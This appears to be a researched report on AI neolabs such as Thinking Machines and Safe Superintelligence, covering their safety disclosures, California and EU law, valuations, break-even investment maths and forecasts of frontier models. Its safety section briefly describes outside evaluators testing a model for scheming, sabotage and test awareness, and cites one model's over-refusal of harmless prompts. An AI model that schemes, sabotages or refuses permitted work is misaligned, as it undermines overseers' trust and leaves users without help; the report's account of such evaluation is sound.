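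Outsiders with access to the model could test this quite easily by teaching it something, closing the conversation, and checking the next day what it remembered and whether it still refused harmful requests. Without access, the claim rests on unnamed experts and on a University of Toronto researcher who praised a model from an anonymous company. A model that kept learning would also complicate safety testing, since its behavior could change after the tests.

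机器之心 reported in late August that Safe Superintelligence had published no research in its first two years, and that its website had long contained little beyond a mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. This is weak evidence about whether its research is going well or badly, because the company set out to release nothing before superintelligence.

*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Nvidia got "rare access" to the company's closely guarded research before investing in July. The article infers that Nvidia had confirmed important progress. The investment is better evidence of progress than a social media post because Nvidia put billions of dollars at risk and its staff can judge technical work.

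Nvidia's assessment is still much weaker evidence than an independent test. Nvidia hasn't published what it saw or how it judged it, so nobody can repeat or check the assessment. It also had another reason to invest: Safe Superintelligence had mainly used Google's chips, and the deal brought it over to Nvidia's. Globes suggests that Nvidia will probably get its money back through chip sales, in which case the deal would pay off even if the research failed. Investors want to know whether an idea might become valuable, and nothing suggests that Nvidia also examined whether the resulting system would be safe.

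### Safety documents

Thinking Machines has published the most about safety. The table shows what is known for each company as of early December 2026. "None found" means that no such document is known, though the company may still do safety work.

| Company | Safety framework | Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside safety evaluation | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Outline; fuller version promised | In Inkling's model card, without scores | Four organizations, in the company's summary | Brief account of a study with refusals removed |
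| Reflection | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Periodic Labs | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Safe Superintelligence | None found | None found | None found | None published by late August |

Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines gave four organizations early access. Scale AI tried to make the model break its rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested whether it would help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The company says none of them found abilities that would add meaningfully to the risk from existing open models. It also says that none of them found the model's safeguards, where relevant, to be meaningfully weaker than those of existing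 open models.

This is a better record than the other three companies have, and it partly keeps the promises Thinking Machines made at its launch. The model card gives exact scores for refusals. On FORTRESS, a test of how models handle dangerous requests, Inkling scored 78.0% on adversarial prompts, compared with 54.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5. On harmless prompts it scored 95.9%, while Claude Fable 5, which evidently refuses too much, scored 55.1%. But refusals aren't a lasting safeguard in an open-weight model, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. The company gives only its conclusion, without figures, on the more important question of how much the model could help a criminal once its refusals are gone.

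Scores would let outsiders see how close Inkling came to being dangerous and whether Inkling 2 came closer. They would also help with a problem in the company's standard. If every developer compares its new model with existing open models, each release can raise the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in risk even if no single developer adds much. Thinking Machines partly recognizes this. It says that a release is not justified just because the model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities, and it also considered whether Inkling's audio and image features or its ease of customization made harmful abilities easier to use.

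As Reflection intended, outside researchers can use Beam's weights and training recipes to look for the model's weaknesses, but they could start only after the release. Reflection may have published safety tests that reporters overlooked, since coverage of the launch focused on cost and coding. If it hasn't, it has left the first round of safety testing to the public.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them must publish basic information when they deploy such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. The law's most demanding duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million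 in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of the four neolabs is known to have had nearly that much revenue in 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company puts one on the EU market. The developer must then document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, although models under a free and open license are exempt from most of the documentation. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The exemption then no longer applies, and the developer must also test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

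The model card doesn't give the amount of compute used to train Inkling, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data, so a model with 41 billion active parameters needs about 246 billion operations per token. Inkling would reach the European threshold after about 41 trillion tokens, which is a plausible amount for a large modern model, so it could be above or below it. It would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, so it's probably below that one unless reinforcement learning added an enormous amount of compute.

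Safe Superintelligence has no model on the market, so the European duties for released models don't yet apply to it. Once it begins a large enough training run, California law will require it to report critical incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. But it won't have to publish anything about a model until it deploys it, and even then it won't need a safety framework if it has no revenue. A company that releases nothing until it has built superintelligence could therefore reach that point before the law's strictest duties apply to it.

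## What deals and forecasts say about the valuations

Most neolabs have little or no revenue, so founders and investors negotiate their valuations. Reports differ on whether a valuation includes the new money. Thinking Machines' 2025 valuation of $12 billion includes about $2 billion of it, while Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) gives the valuation before the investment.

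### Rounds and valuations

The table separates what the companies or their investors have stated from what only the press has reported, as of early December 2026.

| Date | Company | Stated by the company or investor | Reported by the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion raised | |
| April 2025 | Safe Superintelligence | | $2 billion raised at $32 billion |
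| July 2025 | Thinking Machines | About $2 billion raised | $12 billion, including the new money |
| September 2025 | Periodic Labs | $300 million raised | |
| October 2025 | Reflection | $2 billion raised | $8 billion |
| March 2026 | Thinking Machines | Nvidia investment, sum undisclosed | |
| March 2026 | Reflection | | $25 billion before the new money |
| July 2026 | Safe Superintelligence | Nvidia investment, sum undisclosed | $5 billion from Nvidia |
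| November 2026 | Thinking Machines | | Talks to raise $5 billion at $40 billion before the new money |

Reflection's two valuations come from different rounds. The Wall Street Journal story that Low reposted gives $8 billion for October 2025, and FutureSearch gives $25 billion for March 2026. FutureSearch also puts the company's total funding at about $4.6 billion, which implies that it raised about $2.5 billion in March. But Etzioni's GeekWire list, which uses only confirmed rounds and is recent enough to include AMI Labs' March 2026 funding, still shows Reflection at $8 billion. The $25 billion valuation is plausible but unconfirmed.

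In its press release, NVIDIA (2026) called its investment in Safe Superintelligence "substantial" but gave no sum or valuation. Bloomberg reported that the investment was $5 billion, while a source told TechCrunch only that it was multiple billions, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026).

This uncertainty also affects the company's total funding. Safe Superintelligence announced $1 billion in 2024, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup*, and NeoFeed reports another $2 billion in 2025. Nvidia's $5 billion would bring the total to $8 billion, which matches FutureSearch's figure. Noqta gives $7 billion, perhaps because it left out the 2024 round. The higher total is better supported, but AlgeriaTech describes Nvidia's contribution as a mix of cash and compute, so the company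 may have received less than $8 billion in cash. The $32 billion valuation dates from April 2025, and the valuation at which Nvidia invested isn't publicly known.

Nobody is known to have invested in Thinking Machines at a $40 billion valuation either. The company was seeking a valuation of $50 billion in January 2026. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first reported that it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion, then changed the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) traces the details to the venture firm a16z, which had briefed its own investors. The talks were still going on in November, according to *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (孙, 2026). In early December, Sacra's company profile, *Thinking Machines*, still listed a valuation of $12 billion.

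Valuations can rise quickly without a product. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January 2026 and $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October. If the $6 billion includes the new money, the value of the existing shares rose from $1.5 billion to $5 billion in nine months. In that time the company had been rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and cofounder Asher Spector said getting 10% more out of each chip would be hugely valuable. That is a more definite business idea than the company had in January, but it still had nothing on sale.

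### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve companies on Etzioni's list. It put $800 million into Reflection's $2 billion round, by far the largest share, according to The Information, and would supply about half of the money Thinking Machines is seeking. The Information says Nvidia wants more customers because its biggest customers, OpenAI, xAI and Meta, are also buying or designing other chips.

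Critics call such deals circular, since a startup can spend Nvidia's investment on Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia invests $1 billion and the startup spends $600 million of it on systems that cost Nvidia $200 million to make. Nvidia earns $400 million on the sale, so its stake in the startup has in effect cost $600 million. It can therefore accept a higher valuation than an investor who gets only shares. The advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because Nvidia could have sold the systems to someone else. Still, a valuation that Nvidia accepts is weaker evidence of a startup's value than the same valuation accepted by a pension fund.

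Compute agreements can matter as much as funding. Forkast reports that Thinking Machines has agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation systems, starting in early 2027. (The gigawatt figure refers to the electricity the systems use, and is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Safe Superintelligence expects its Nvidia deal to increase its compute about tenfold. Reflection's access to compute is much less secure. FutureSearch reports that Reflection rents compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. That is $1.8 billion a year, so all the money Reflection has raised would cover about two and a half years of rent if it spent nothing on anything else.

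Investors may also pay a headline sum in stages, as the Financial Times' Lex column has pointed out. Fortune (2025) reported, for example, that under its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Nvidia would invest progressively as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt of new computing capacity. Nothing public shows whether the Safe Superintelligence deal works the same way, so the company may not have received all of the $5 billion committed.

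It is hard to know how much control founders keep, because private companies rarely publish how founders' votes compare with investors'. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell who could force a product launch or a sale. Etzioni finds ten to twenty investors in a typical round, which probably makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that its business model would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

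### Why skeptics expect most of these companies to fail

Etzioni's twelve companies had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. He assumes that early-stage investors want ten times their money and that most of the companies will return nothing, so a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion.

That target is too demanding. Investors aim for a tenfold return on one startup because they expect others to fail, so asking for ten times the value of the whole group counts the failures twice. Before allowing for later rounds, a winner worth $127 billion would match the group's total value even if the other eleven failed, and one worth about $380 billion would triple it. Etzioni's total is already out of date, though. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports talks at more than three times the robotics company's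 valuation on the list. That figure and later ones for Reflection and Thinking Machines would bring the total to about $186 billion.

Etzioni compares neolabs most closely to biotech companies, which also spend years on science before they have anything to sell. Fewer than 10% of drugs that haven't yet begun human trials reach the market. Yet a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016 found that together they created more than $100 billion in net shareholder value, although over half failed. Etzioni worries that neolab investors write one large check based on a résumé, whereas biotech investors release money as a drug passes scientific tests.

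The contrast is weaker if neolab investors also pay in stages. But payments tied to new data centers, as in the OpenAI deal, depend on construction, not on whether the research works. A drug company also has to show its trial results to a regulator, while investors in Safe Superintelligence have to rely on whatever private access to its research they get, if any.

The investor Howard Marks calls backing such companies "lottery-ticket thinking", because investors accept an overwhelming chance of failure for an enormous possible payoff. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital told the Journal that most neolabs will produce something only slightly better than what exists, which won't be enough to matter. Even if both are right, an investment that will probably fail can still be worth making if the valuation is low enough.

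The cost of compute makes the neolabs less likely to succeed. Axios argues that even the smartest approach will need billions, if not trillions, of dollars in infrastructure. Radical Ventures estimates that the leading labs have raised nearly $400 billion, compared with $15 billion for neolabs pursuing general intelligence. If one of those neolabs finds a better method, it may still lack the money to use it at scale before an incumbent copies it.

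Investors are also paying largely for people, who can leave. Five employees left Thinking Machines in one week of January 2026, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder. Contrary Research reports that Meta had approached more than a dozen of the startup's researchers the previous summer and reportedly offered cofounder Andrew Tulloch $1.5 billion over several years. A third of the team had left by November 2026, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026). Safe Superintelligence has lost only one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, but with about 50 employees it is less able to absorb departures.

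Despite the departures, the valuation under discussion for Thinking Machines is more than three times its 2025 valuation, though below the $50 billion it sought in January. Investors may still value the company highly because it now has models, a training service and a large supply of chips. Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, has no product to fall back on if its researchers leave.

### What the investors hope for

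Radical Ventures presents OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. The two companies raised only $5.3 billion between them in the seven years before ChatGPT and now have tens of billions of dollars in annualized revenue. An outcome above a trillion dollars is no longer hypothetical either, since Deutscher (2026) reported such a valuation for OpenAI in November, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

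These precedents show that such success is possible, but not that it is likely. Radical counts more than 40 neolabs, which together have raised over $40 billion, and only a few can reach the top. They also have to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had far fewer competitors when they started.

Radical accepts that most neolabs won't reach the frontier. In its best scenario, one neolab does, and the return pays for an investor's whole portfolio. The middle scenario is a sale or an acquihire. In the worst scenario, the money and confidence run out, researchers leave for the incumbents, and the company shuts down or sells cheaply.

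An acquihire limits investors' losses less reliably than they often assume. Radical warns that some of these deals limit what investors receive, that regulators are examining them more closely, and that the number of likely buyers is shrinking. A potential buyer can also hire the best researchers one by one, as OpenAI and Meta did at Thinking Machines, and pay the investors nothing. Etzioni cites Inflection AI, which raised $1.5 billion before Microsoft hired its team and licensed its technology in 2024.

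Radical invests in neolabs, so it has a stake in this argument. It led a $1.2 billion round for Discovery Loop, according to a Financial Times report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page in December 2026. Its warnings about acquihires are more persuasive than its optimism because they go against its interests.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose an investor buys shares in Safe Superintelligence at its 2025 valuation of $32 billion, and the company ends up worth either $1 trillion or nothing. The investor breaks even on average if the chance of success is 32 divided by 1,000, or 3.2%.

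This leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares to raise money, each earlier investor owns a smaller fraction of it. If later rounds halve the investor's stake, the company needs a 6.4% chance of success.

Investors also want a return for waiting and taking risks. At 20% a year, money multiplies by about 3.6 over seven years (1.2⁷), so the required chance rises by the same factor, to about 23%. The table repeats the calculation for other prices, including the $45 billion at which Thinking Machines would be valued after its reported round.

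| Valuation paid | Chance needed to break even | If later rounds halve the stake | If investors also require 20% a year for seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion (Flapping Airplanes, January 2026) | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| $6 billion (Flapping Airplanes, October 2026) | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| $32 billion (Safe Superintelligence, 2025) | 3.2% | 6.4% | 23% |
| $45 billion (Thinking Machines, if the round closes) | 4.5% | 9% | 32% |

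These results depend heavily on the assumption that investors get nothing unless the company reaches a trillion dollars. They would also do well if it ended up worth $200 billion, and allowing for such outcomes would lower the required chance of reaching a trillion. Assuming that every failure returned the original investment after seven years, without interest, would have a smaller effect, lowering the required chance for Safe Superintelligence from 23% to about 18%.

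Treating an investment as a lottery ticket is therefore easier to defend at a valuation of $1.5 billion than at $32 billion. An early investor in Flapping Airplanes could reasonably think it had a 1% chance of becoming the next OpenAI. Someone who invests in Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion on the same reasoning has to think its chance is nearly 25%, or expect a good return from a smaller success.

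### FutureSearch's forecasts

FutureSearch has forecast when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. A company that releases models must have one in the top five on a recognized index. A company that doesn't can qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is in the same class. The main figure in each cell is FutureSearch's median forecast, and the ranges appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

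| Company | First frontier model | Compute at end of 2028, in gigawatts | Total raised by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 (November 2027 to July 2039) | 0.29 (0.06 to 1.09) | $12.5 billion ($8 billion to $34 billion) |
| Reflection | October 2031 (June 2028 to never) | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.6) | $7.6 billion ($3 billion to $18 billion) |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 (July 2028 to June 2041) | 0.9 (0.15 to 1.8) | $8.8 billion ($2 billion to $25 billion) |
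| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 (August 2029 to never) | 0.16 (0.025 to 0.75) | $4.5 billion ($1.1 billion to $15 billion) |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 (June 2029 to never) | 0.21 (0.01 to 1.15) | $6.5 billion ($0.8 billion to $30 billion) |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 (September 2030 to never) | 0.028 (0.003 to 0.21) | $2.6 billion ($1 billion to $9 billion) |

These ranges are so wide that the order of the first three companies means little. The late dates for Ineffable and AMI partly reflect the definition, since current indexes don't measure what either company is building.

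Having a top-five model doesn't necessarily make a lab a trillion-dollar company, because other labs may have better models and customers may prefer a cheaper one. So even if Safe Superintelligence has an even chance of a frontier model by April 2031, that doesn't mean it clears the 23% in the calculation. A company can also succeed commercially without a frontier model. FutureSearch itself expects that Thinking Machines could become a great business without ever reaching the frontier.

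### The claim that backers are betting against superintelligence

FutureSearch argues that neolabs' backers must expect language models to plateau. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed soon, each model could help build a better one (recursive self-improvement), and companies with far less compute would have little hope of catching up. A neolab that reached the frontier in 2031 would then be too late. FutureSearch helped produce the timelines behind the AI 2027 scenario and expects superhuman abilities around 2031, so its argument depends partly on its own forecast of how fast the incumbents will progress.

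Some investors are plainly betting on self-improvement. Radical lists Recursive and Inherent as neolabs that want models to improve their own design, and owns a stake in Inherent. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia and the venture firm Menlo backed another such company in November 2026. These investors are betting that someone will succeed, though they may be wrong to think that a small company can do it first.

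Other investors may not need a view about superintelligence. Someone who invested in Flapping Airplanes in January could profit by selling to a later investor or a larger company, long before anyone knows whether its research works. Nvidia can profit from selling chips whichever lab wins.

FutureSearch makes a stronger case about when neolab shares would pay off than about what their owners believe. If an incumbent builds superintelligence in the next few years, most of the shares will probably be worth little, so their value comes mainly from futures in which that doesn't happen. But Sequoia and a16z have also backed the incumbents, according to Etzioni. For them, a stake in a company like AMI can be insurance in case language models stall, even if they don't expect that to happen.
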